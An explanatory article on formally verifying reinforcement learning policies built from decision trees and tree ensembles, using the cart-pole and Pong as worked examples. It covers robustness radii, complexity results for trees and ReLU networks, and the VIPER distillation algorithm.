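# Verifying reinforcement learning policies built from decision trees and mixtures of expert trees

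## What does it mean to verify a policy learned by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward over time. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Verifying a policy means proving mathematically that it has a stated property, for instance that a robot it controls never falls over. Most policies are deep neural networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for such networks as a major barrier to their use in areas like driving and energy supply. One response is to give the policy a simpler structure, such as a decision tree or a mixture of several "expert" trees, and verify that instead.

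The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a tuple

$$\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, where a state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. $A$ is the set of actions, $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a function $\pi: S \to A$. An episode is one run from a start state to an end, its return is the total reward over the episode, and training increases the average return.

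In many test environments nothing is random once the episode has begun. A function $f$ then takes the place of $P$, and policy and environment together form a *closed loop*:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

Each action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. Small errors can therefore build up over many steps, which is the main reason checking a policy differs from checking, say, an image classifier.

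### The cart-pole and a tree that balances it

The cart-pole is a small control problem that researchers have used since the 1980s. A pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart on a frictionless track, and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Left alone, the pole topples within seconds, which readers can try on Imperial College London's interactive teaching page, *Why CartPole?*

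Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents the standard benchmark. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The two actions push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The episode ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12 degrees (about 0.2095 radians) from upright or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Every step earns a reward of 1, up to a limit of 500 steps, or 200 in the older version. *package fehu*, a port of the benchmark to OCaml, lists the physical constants, including a cart ten times as heavy as the pole and a time step of 0.02 seconds, so a full episode of 500 steps lasts ten seconds. These constants and the equations of motion make up the *environment model*, which can be used to compute the next state from the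 current state and the push.

A decision tree is a policy in the form of nested yes-or-no tests. The smallest useful one has three nodes, with a test at the root and an action at each of two leaves. For example, it might push left if $\omega \leq 0$ and right otherwise. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained a neural network to hold the pole up while driving the cart to the right, distilled it into trees of various sizes, and found that three nodes were enough for the maximum return of 200.

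Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, print a slightly larger tree for the cart-pole, with two tests and three leaves:

- If $\theta \leq -0.014$, push left.
- Otherwise, if $\omega \leq -0.201$, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

If the pole leans left by more than about 0.8 degrees, the cart moves left to get back under it. The cart also moves left if the pole is swinging left quickly, and otherwise it moves right. The tree does not test the cart's position or velocity. Each leaf has a *leaf region*, the set of all states that end up there. Because every test compares one variable with one number, each region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, some of them infinitely long. At the benchmark's start states, only the test on $\theta$ matters for the first push, since no start state has an angular velocity below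 −0.05. The test on $\omega$ can decide the second push, because with the benchmark's constants one push to the right lowers the angular velocity by about 0.3.

### Testing and proof

The usual way to judge a policy is to run one episode from each of $N$ random start states and report the average return. This takes little effort and requires only a simulator or the real machine, not knowledge of the system's equations. But the cart-pole's start set is a continuous box, and any test visits only finitely many points in it. If 1,000 random episodes pass without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 episodes in 1,000 fail, but not that none do.

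This gap occurs in practice. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 million start states for one cart-pole tree with a near-maximal average return and found failures from just 12 of them. At that rate, only about one in 8,000 tests of 1,000 episodes each would find a failure.

A proof establishes a statement about every start state in a set $S_0$, rather than an average over samples. The statement covers the 12 bad starts too, because a single start state that violates it makes it false. Testing is still needed because, as Corso, Moss and colleagues observe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification. They review methods that search a simulator for failures, look for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Such a search can show that a policy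 is unsafe, but the policy may still be unsafe if the search finds no failures.

### Inputs, verdicts and soundness

Verifying a closed loop requires a policy, an environment model and a property. The property includes the set of start states and the *horizon*, which is the number of steps or length of time the claim covers. A claim that omits any of these, such as "this tree is safe", is too vague to prove. An example of a provable claim is "from every start state in $[-0.05, 0.05]^4$, under these equations, this tree keeps the pole within 12 degrees for 200 steps".

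The verifier can return a proof or a *counterexample*, meaning a start state or trajectory that violates the property. It can also fail to finish. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes a procedure for random environments that treats a search as inconclusive if it exceeds its time limit. When the verifier of König and colleagues runs out of memory, they report the number of steps it has covered so far, which is a weaker but still proven result. Schilling and colleagues show that the safety of systems under decision-tree control is undecidable even for the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. With a finite horizon, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in the worst case.

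A verifier is *sound* if its "safe" verdict is always true of the model it was given. Soundness does not guarantee that the model matches the real machine, or that an "unsafe" verdict is true. Many verifiers compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach and perhaps some that it cannot. If this set stays clear of the failure region, so does the set of reachable states. If it overlaps the failure region, the overlap may contain only states that the closed loop cannot reach. This is why König and colleagues treat a "safe" verdict as a proof but concede that an "unsafe" one may be wrong. The easiest protection is to simulate the supposed counterexample and see whether the failure occurs. Even a program that never returns "safe" is sound, so the difficulty is in building a sound verifier that still reaches a verdict on policies that matter.

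One common tool avoids the surplus by working with exact formulas. An *SMT solver* (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and determines whether any values of the variables make it true. To prove a property, one gives the solver the property's negation. Take the modest claim that the pole cannot pass its limit in a single step. In the benchmark's step-by-step model the next angle is $\theta' = \theta + 0.02\,\omega$, so the formula for the solver is

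$$|\theta| \leq 0.05 \;\wedge\; |\omega| \leq 0.05 \;\wedge\; \theta' = \theta + 0.02\,\omega \;\wedge\; |\theta'| > 0.2095 .$$

The largest possible value of $\theta'$ is 0.051, so the formula has no solution. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which is the proof. If there had been a solution, its values of $\theta$ and $\omega$ would have been the counterexample. Bastani and colleagues applied Z3, a widely used solver, in the same way to ten steps of the cart-pole, with a linear approximation of the motion. Z3 finished in 1.5 seconds, but ten steps at the benchmark's pace cover only a fifth of a second of balancing.

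### Properties of the closed loop

Most properties that people care about concern what happens over time, and for these the verifier needs an environment model.

**Invariance** means that the system never leaves a safe set:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \leq n: \; s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} .$$

For the cart-pole, the safe set contains all states with $|x| \leq 2.4$ and $|\theta| \leq 0.2095$. The claim covers four seconds when $n = 200$, and all time if the bound on $t$ is dropped.

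**Reach-avoid** adds a task. The system must arrive in a goal set $G$ within the horizon and must not enter an error set $E$ on the way:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \exists t \leq n: \; s_t \in G \;\wedge\; \forall k \leq t: \, s_k \notin E .$$

A vehicle that must reach a parking bay without a collision is a typical reach-avoid problem. A policy that stands still may satisfy invariance, but it fails here unless the vehicle starts in the goal. If the error set is empty, the formula reduces to reachability. Invariance is also closely related, since staying in the safe set means never reaching its complement. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) therefore treats reach-avoid as the general form of both.

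**Stability** is a notion from control theory and concerns the long run. In the definition that Bastani and colleagues use, there is a region $U$ around the target state (here the origin) from which the system always converges to it:

$$\forall s_0 \in U: \; \lim_{t \to \infty} s(t) = 0 .$$

Textbook definitions of stability usually also require that states close to the target stay close on the way to it. Stability is a much stronger requirement than not falling over. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for cart-pole had a perfect return of 200 but was not stable, and neither was the network it came from, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. A tree whose leaves contain only a full push left or a full push right cannot be stable in this sense, because even at the balance point it pushes the cart away. For their stability proof, Bastani and colleagues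 switched to leaves that compute a force from the state.

**A bound on the probability of failure** is the natural property when the environment itself is random, with gusts of wind or slipping wheels. The next state then depends on a noise term as well, and the claim becomes

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0: \; \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s_0}\big(\exists t \leq n: s_t \notin S_{\text{safe}}\big) \leq \delta .$$

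A verified probability bound differs from a failure rate measured in tests because the probability is taken only over the noise, and the bound must hold from every start state. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) addresses the reach-avoid version, in which the policy must reach the target and avoid the unsafe set with probability at least $\rho$ from each start state.

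A lower bound on the probability of staying safe can prove that a policy meets the required level, while an upper bound can prove that it falls short. According to *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025), the established methods for systems that move in discrete steps typically give only the lower bound, so they can't show that a policy misses the required level.

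König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is good enough for safety-critical use. That standard is reasonable when the environment is deterministic or its disturbances have a known limit. When arbitrarily large disturbances are possible, even if unlikely, every policy will fail occasionally, and the most anyone can prove is a bound on how often it fails.

### Properties of the policy alone

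Some properties concern a single decision, and checking them requires no model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues call these "step-wise", as opposed to "multi-step" properties of the closed loop. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the policy must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading that fits this situation. To check this, a verifier needs only the policy and the set of readings.

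The best-known property of this kind is **local robustness**, which requires the same action for all states near a given state $s_0$:

$$\forall s: \; \|s - s_0\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s) = \pi(s_0) .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any single variable, so the condition describes a box around $s_0$. When the condition holds, sensor errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in each variable cannot change the action. The two-test tree above pushes right when all four variables are zero. Changing this to a left push takes a shift of 0.014 in the angle or 0.201 in the angular velocity, so the tree is robust at that state for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.014. Bastani and colleagues studied robustness mainly because it can be checked without knowing the dynamics. It was the property they verified for the Atari game Pong, where they had no model of the dynamics.

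Robustness shows only that the action stays the same under small changes to the state, not that the action is right. A policy that always pushes left is robust at every state for any $\varepsilon$, but it drops the pole almost at once. Any policy that uses both pushes has to switch between them somewhere, so it is not robust at some states near the switch, even if it balances the pole well. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety as errors compound over a long run.

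## Why is a decision tree easier to check than a neural network?

A property such as local robustness covers infinitely many states. A decision tree assigns the same action to every state in a leaf region, so a verifier can check a short list of these box-shaped regions instead of individual states. A neural network also divides the state space into regions where it behaves simply, but there can be far too many to list.

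### Boxes and linear pieces

A tree with $L$ leaves divides the state space into $L$ non-overlapping boxes, one per leaf. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these boxes from the root down. The root's box is the entire space. At a test such as $s_i \leq \eta$, the left child gets the part of the box where the test is true and the right child gets the rest, so each split changes the range of only one variable. Each leaf assigns one action to its box, so the list of $L$ boxes and their actions describes the policy completely.

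Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns *ReLU* ("rectified linear unit") networks. Each ReLU node adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the total. The node is active if $z$ is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive nodes, the network reduces to a linear function, and the states that produce this pattern form a region with flat sides. A network with $n$ ReLU nodes has $2^n$ conceivable patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a solver which treats every node as a choice between two cases may have to solve $2^n$ subproblems, and that this also happens in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks.

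Many of the $2^n$ patterns never occur for any state, but the number that do occur can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. A standard example has one state variable $x$ between 0 and 1, and a layer of two ReLU nodes that computes

$$t(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max\!\left(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and then falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy of the layer doubles the number of linear pieces, because the second copy completes its rise and fall once while the first is rising and again while the first is falling. Twenty such layers contain only 40 ReLU nodes but produce $2^{20}$ linear pieces, over a million.

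Suppose the policy pushes left when the final output is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and right otherwise. Its action then changes $2^{20}$ times between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and a tree that copied it exactly would need more than a million leaves. Size is therefore a reliable measure of how complicated a policy's behaviour can be for a tree, but not for a network. The disadvantage of trees is that some policies can be represented by a small network but not by a small tree. An axis-aligned tree cannot exactly represent even a single slanted boundary, such as "push left if $\theta + \omega \leq 0$", and can only approximate it with a staircase of boxes.

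### Local robustness of a single tree

The *robustness radius* of a policy at a state $s$ is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which local robustness stops holding. To find it for a tree, one first needs the distance from $s$ to a leaf region. If leaf $\ell$ has the bounds $[l_i, u_i]$ for each variable $i$, the distance is

$$d(s, \ell) = \max_i \; \max(l_i - s_i, \; s_i - u_i, \; 0).$$

The inner maximum is the amount by which variable $i$ has to change to enter the leaf's range, and it is zero if the variable is already inside. In a box, the range of one variable does not depend on the values of the others. All the variables can therefore make their smallest necessary change at once, and the largest of these changes is the distance. The robustness radius is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different action:

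$$r(s) = \min_{\ell \,:\, a_\ell \neq \pi(s)} d(s, \ell).$$

The three-leaf cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues pushes the cart left in the state $\theta = -0.03$, $\omega = -0.25$, where the pole leans slightly left and is swinging further left.

| Leaf | Range of $\theta$ | Range of $\omega$ | Action | Change needed in $\theta$ | Change needed in $\omega$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
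| 1 | up to −0.014 | any | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | above −0.014 | up to −0.201 | left | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 3 | above −0.014 | above −0.201 | right | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

Leaf 2 is the nearest neighbour, but it does not count because it has the same action. To reach leaf 3, both variables must change. The angular velocity needs the larger change, 0.049, so that is the robustness radius. An error of 0.016 in the angle would move the state to a different leaf, but the push would stay the same.

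At exactly the radius, the answer depends on which leaf the boundary belongs to. This makes no practical difference, but a formal proof has to assign the boundary to the correct leaf. More importantly, $\theta$ is an angle in radians and $\omega$ a speed in radians per second, so using a single $\varepsilon$ assumes that an error of 0.049 is equally serious in each. If one sensor is less accurate than the other, one can divide each variable's change by its sensor's typical error before taking the maximum and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

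Chen and colleagues show that this method takes time proportional to $nd$ for a tree with $n$ nodes and $d$ state variables, and that a more careful version takes time proportional to $n$ alone. The faster version computes distances on the way down the tree. Each split narrows the range of only one variable, so the distance to a child's box is the larger of the distance to its parent's box and the change now needed in that variable. This takes one comparison per node. The running time does not depend on the size of the radius. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives the same $nd$ bound for other distance measures, such as straight-line distance.

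Some trees use oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several variables. The simple formula doesn't work for their slanted leaf regions, because changing one variable affects how much the others have to change. A linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, can still find the distance to each leaf in polynomial time.

### Ensembles and networks in the worst case

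This check is fast because the policy is a single tree. Many practical models are *ensembles*, which add up the outputs of several trees. An ensemble policy with two actions might push right if the sum is positive and left otherwise. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether any input makes such a sum positive is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

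The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into trees. The goal of the puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "$A$ or not $B$ or $C$", is true. Each variable becomes an input, which counts as true if it is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a small tree with three tests and four leaves. If there are 13 clauses, the leaf reached when the clause is false has the value −13, and the other three leaves have the value 1. The trees' values then add up to 13 if all the clauses are true, and to at most $12 - 13 = -1$ if any clause is false. A fast method for finding an input with a positive sum would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Each tree is trivial to check on its own, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

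Chen and colleagues give a more precise estimate. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ state variables, an exact check takes time of the order of

$$\min\{\, n^K, \; (2Kn)^d \,\}.$$

The first term counts the ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The second is smaller when there are few variables, because only a limited number of these combinations have boxes that overlap. With 20 trees of 16 leaves each, the first term is about $10^{24}$, while for the cart-pole's four variables the second is about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$. That is still a lot of computation, but for a fixed number of variables the second term grows only polynomially with the number of trees.

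For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute a lower bound on the robustness radius instead of the exact value. On an ensemble of 200 trees that classifies handwritten digits, computing the bound took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with around 10 minutes for an exact method. Another option is to train ensembles that are easier to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* defines a restricted class, "large-spread" ensembles, that can be checked in time on the order of $N + m \log m$, where $m$ is the number of trees and $N$ is the total number of nodes.

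Verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as it is for unrestricted ensembles. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the proof. One gap was in the argument that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The original argument relied on guessing an input and running it through the network, but did not rule out that every suitable input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which nodes are active. This leaves only a linear program, which has a solution of reasonable size if it has one at all.

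The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of patterns, which can double with every extra ReLU node. Each pattern is easy to check, so the whole problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so making the network shallow does not remove the worst case.

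A particular network can be easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues built their solver, Reluplex, to avoid most of the case splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting some nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has repaired the same node several times. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and therefore about $10^{90}$ conceivable patterns. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the number of patterns, but it still took four and a half days of computing time. The solver ran out of time on the other four networks.

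Reluplex's running time also depended heavily on the size of the region. At one input, it took 6 seconds to prove robustness for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. Over a larger region, more of the network's nodes can usually be either active or inactive, so Reluplex has more cases to consider.

### The Pong comparison

Bastani and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy directly on the Atari game Pong. Their tree had 769 nodes (384 tests and 385 leaves). It received the position and motion of the ball and paddle as numbers, not the screen image, and won every round. They computed the robustness radius at five random states. For every leaf with a different action, they used a linear program to find the nearest state in its region. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and the radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

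Bastani and colleagues then ran Reluplex on a neural network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. On those four, it took between about 4 and 220 times as long as the check on the tree. They also located the network's radius less precisely, to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the tree imitated a network that plays from screen images, while Reluplex checked a separate network trained on the position and motion data. That network's true radii may have been larger or smaller than the tree's, which affects how hard they were to find. Second, Reluplex dates from 2017, and network verifiers have improved a lot since then. But checking the tree could also be much faster. The method of Chen and colleagues needs only one comparison per node, or 769 for this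 tree, which a modern processor completes in far less than a second.

Comparing two trees gives a more reliable result. A simpler distillation method needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as the other tree, and checking it took 36 to 40 seconds per state, about 13 times as long. This fits the theory's prediction that the time needed to check a tree grows roughly in line with its size. A method that produces smaller trees therefore also makes them faster to verify.

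### Network verification in 2026

The most successful network verifiers today rely less on solving cases exactly and more on *bound propagation*. They start with the range of each input and compute, layer by layer, a range that surely contains each node's output. The simplest version treats every node separately, which is fast but often too pessimistic. Take a small network that computes

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

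for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simple method concludes that $y$ could be as large as 2. In fact $y = |x|$, which never exceeds 1, because the two terms are never positive at the same time.

A better method bounds each ReLU node with straight lines. On this range, $\max(0, x)$ never exceeds $(x+1)/2$, and $\max(0, -x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the two lines, $x$ cancels and the upper bound is exactly 1. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the input range or fixes one node as active or inactive, then tries again on each part. This strategy, called branch and bound, can still require exponentially many splits, but good linear bounds often complete the proof for a whole region without splitting it further.

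Marzari and colleagues compare current tools for verifying that ReLU networks that choose among a few actions are robust to sensor noise. The networks are policies for the cart-pole, a lunar lander, aircraft collision avoidance and Dubins rejoin, another aircraft task. Many tools now perform similarly on the ACAS Xu benchmark, but on the reinforcement learning tasks, tools based on bound propagation consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, scale especially well. The four-day proofs of 2017 therefore don't reflect what network verifiers can do now.

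A tree is still much easier to check than a neural network when the task is to find exactly which states lead the policy to choose a given action. For a tree, the answer is the list of leaf regions with that action, which a single pass produces. For a ReLU network, Marzari and colleagues describe exact enumeration as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle like 3-SAT. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, an approximate method, took 12.8 seconds but found only 90.8% of the region. On the cart-pole, PREMAP took 32 seconds and found 75.5%. Sampling-based methods were faster, taking 2 to 4.5 seconds for slightly more coverage, but about 0.3% of what they reported was wrong. This matters for repairing a policy, since an engineer who wants to correct an unsafe action needs to know all the states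 in which it occurs.

Those benchmarks include only networks. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), compare trees and networks more closely than the Pong experiment does, because their trees imitate the networks they are compared with. They trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees on four groups of tasks, including stacking blocks, handling aircraft parts for Airbus and steering a small robot. They then used the same algorithm on both kinds of policy to check whether the closed loop could reach an unsafe state. The algorithm groups states together and repeatedly uses a solver to check whether the policy can move from one group to another. They used Veritas, a solver designed for trees, for the ensembles and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, for the networks.

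On the tasks with whole-number states, the ensembles were faster to verify than their teachers in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude. Several were proved safe, some within seconds, while the check on the teacher timed out after 12 hours. The ensembles usually performed as well as their teachers, though sometimes not on the Airbus task. Checking an ensemble is NP-complete in the worst case, just as it is for a network, so the theory that explains why a single tree is easy to check does not explain the ensembles' advantage. That advantage seems to come from their modest size and a specialised solver, Veritas. When Jain and colleagues replaced Veritas with the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, verification was at least ten times slower on all but the smallest tasks.

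Their study does not settle how trees compare with the best network verifiers of 2026, because it used Marabou, an exact solver, and Marzari and colleagues find that such solvers scale worse than bound propagation. A tree may now have only a slight practical advantage over a small network when checking robustness at a single state. A single tree still has a clear advantage for listing every state in which an action occurs, or for checking robustness exactly with a guaranteed short running time. Jain and colleagues present the better trade-off between performance and ease of verification as a hypothesis that needs much more work.

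### Where a tree makes the proof harder

The sharp boundaries that make a tree easy to check for one decision can be a drawback when checking many steps. Chen and colleagues describe trees as non-continuous step functions and note that methods for verifying networks do not apply to them directly. Two almost identical states on either side of a split can lead to opposite actions, such as a full push left and a full push right. On the cart-pole, each push changes the angular velocity by about 0.3 in one step, so the two angular velocities end up about 0.6 apart.

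Many networks instead output a force that changes gradually with the state. For example, a controller's force might go steadily from a full push left to a full push right as the angle rises from −0.2 to 0.2. Two states whose angles differ by 0.001 then get forces that differ by 0.5% of a full push. After one step, this difference in force causes a difference of about 0.0015 between their angular velocities.

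This matters for verifiers that follow a whole set of states through the closed loop. Marzari and colleagues describe one such method for networks, which uses linear approximations to over-approximate the reachable set at each step. If nearby states get similar forces, the set tends to stay in one piece, and a single approximation can describe how it moves. When a set crosses a split in a tree, the verifier has to cut it in two and follow each part. If every part crosses one split at every step, there are 1,024 parts after ten steps. The verifier can merge the parts into one larger set, but this loosens the over-approximation and makes a false alarm more likely.

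A smooth network has this advantage only if its output reaches the environment directly. If the network has to choose between two fixed pushes, its action also jumps at the boundary between them. That boundary may be curved or broken into many pieces, while a tree's splits are flat and easy to locate. A tree can avoid some jumps if each leaf computes a force from the state, as in the tree that Bastani and colleagues used for their stability proof. The action then changes smoothly within each leaf's region, although it may still jump between regions.

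## How is a tree policy obtained from reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy in many small steps. The training algorithm estimates how the return would change if each number in the policy changed slightly, then adjusts the numbers to increase it. This works for a neural network because its output changes gradually with its weights. In a decision tree, moving a threshold from 0.010 to 0.011 usually changes no action in the training data, and any action that does change switches abruptly from one push to the other. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. The most common solution is to train a network first and distil it into a tree.

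### Distillation with VIPER

The simplest kind of distillation records the states that the teacher visits, labels each one with the teacher's action and fits a tree to the result. But the tree will sometimes make mistakes that lead to states the teacher never visited. For example, a good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole almost upright, so the training data contain no examples of how to recover when the pole leans eight degrees.

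An older algorithm called DAGGER (short for "dataset aggregation") solves this by collecting states from the student's own episodes and taking only the labels from the teacher. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues developed for trees, adds a weighting to DAGGER. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current student for $M$ episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no student yet, so the teacher takes its place.
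2. Label each recorded state with the teacher's action.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from this pool, choosing states where a mistake is costly more often.
5. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART picks the test that best separates the actions, splits the data accordingly and does the same again on each part.

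After $N$ rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each. Only the last step of the loop is specific to trees, so the loop can also train other students, including mixtures of expert trees.

The weights in step 4 come from the teacher's *Q-function*. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher from then on. $V(s)$ is the expected total reward if the teacher also chooses the action in $s$. The weight of a state is

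$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the most reward that a single wrong action there can lose.

Suppose the data contain only two cart-pole states. In state A the pole is nearly upright, and pushing the cart either way is fine. In state B the pole is about to pass its limit.

| State | Times in the data | $Q$ for left | $Q$ for right | Teacher's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 99 | left | 1 |
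| B | 10 | 10 | 90 | right | 80 |

Suppose also that the tree may have only one leaf, so it must push the same way in both states. Without weights, CART chooses left, which agrees with the teacher in 90 cases out of 100. Each of the ten mistakes in state B has a loss of 80, for a total of 800. With weights, state A counts for 90 × 1 = 90 and state B for 10 × 80 = 800, so about 90% of the resampled data come from B and CART chooses right. The tree now disagrees with the teacher in 90 cases out of 100, but the total loss is only 90.

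VIPER weights each state by the return lost if the policy takes the worst action there instead of the best. This is exactly the loss from a mistake when there are only two actions, but with three or more, VIPER weights a mild error in a dangerous state as heavily as a disastrous one.

When a teacher has no Q-function, only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability instead of $Q$. This is justified in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, but a network trained in another way may strongly prefer one action in a state where the choice matters little.

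### The performance bound

The theory behind the weighting starts from an exact identity. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a policy, defined as minus its expected return, and let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode. Then

$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the student, the states $s_t$ are the ones the student visits, and $V_t$ and $Q_t$ are the teacher's values with $T - t$ steps left. Each term is the reward lost by letting the student choose one action and then handing control back to the teacher. When the terms are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the two returns. A student that loses little in each state it visits therefore loses little overall.

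From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound that holds with high probability for the best student found in enough rounds:

$$J(\text{student}) \leq J(\text{teacher}) + T\varepsilon + \tilde{O}(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average weighted training loss of the best policy that the student's format allows, and $\tilde{O}(1)$ is constant up to logarithmic factors. DAGGER's bound has $uT\varepsilon$ in place of $T\varepsilon$. Its $\varepsilon$ measures unweighted mistakes, and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. On the cart-pole, one wrong push can lose all the remaining reward, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound then grows with $T^2$. VIPER's weighting moves this factor into $\varepsilon$, so the improvement depends on the student being accurate in the critical states.

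They also construct a corridor where counting a policy's disagreements with the teacher misjudges how good the policy is. The teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of $T$. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the turn, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it earns nearly as much as the teacher from a second reward at the other end.

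However, nobody has proved this bound for VIPER itself, so for trees it is only a guide. The proof covers Q-DAGGER, a version of the algorithm whose training loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A decision tree's loss is not convex, and CART chooses its splits greedily. The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of $T$ and the square of the largest possible loss. For a cart-pole episode of 200 steps, where both are about 200, the product of the squares is 1.6 billion. In practice VIPER runs for a few dozen rounds, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

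### Tree size and return

Bastani and colleagues compared the sizes of the trees that VIPER and plain DAGGER needed to reach a given score on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. For a score of 0, VIPER needed 31 nodes and DAGGER needed 127. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAGGER needed 3,459. For a perfect score, VIPER needed 769 and DAGGER needed 7,967. Raising the score from 20 to 21 therefore made VIPER's tree about six times as large.

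Harder control tasks can require much larger trees. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes achieved a return of 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189.

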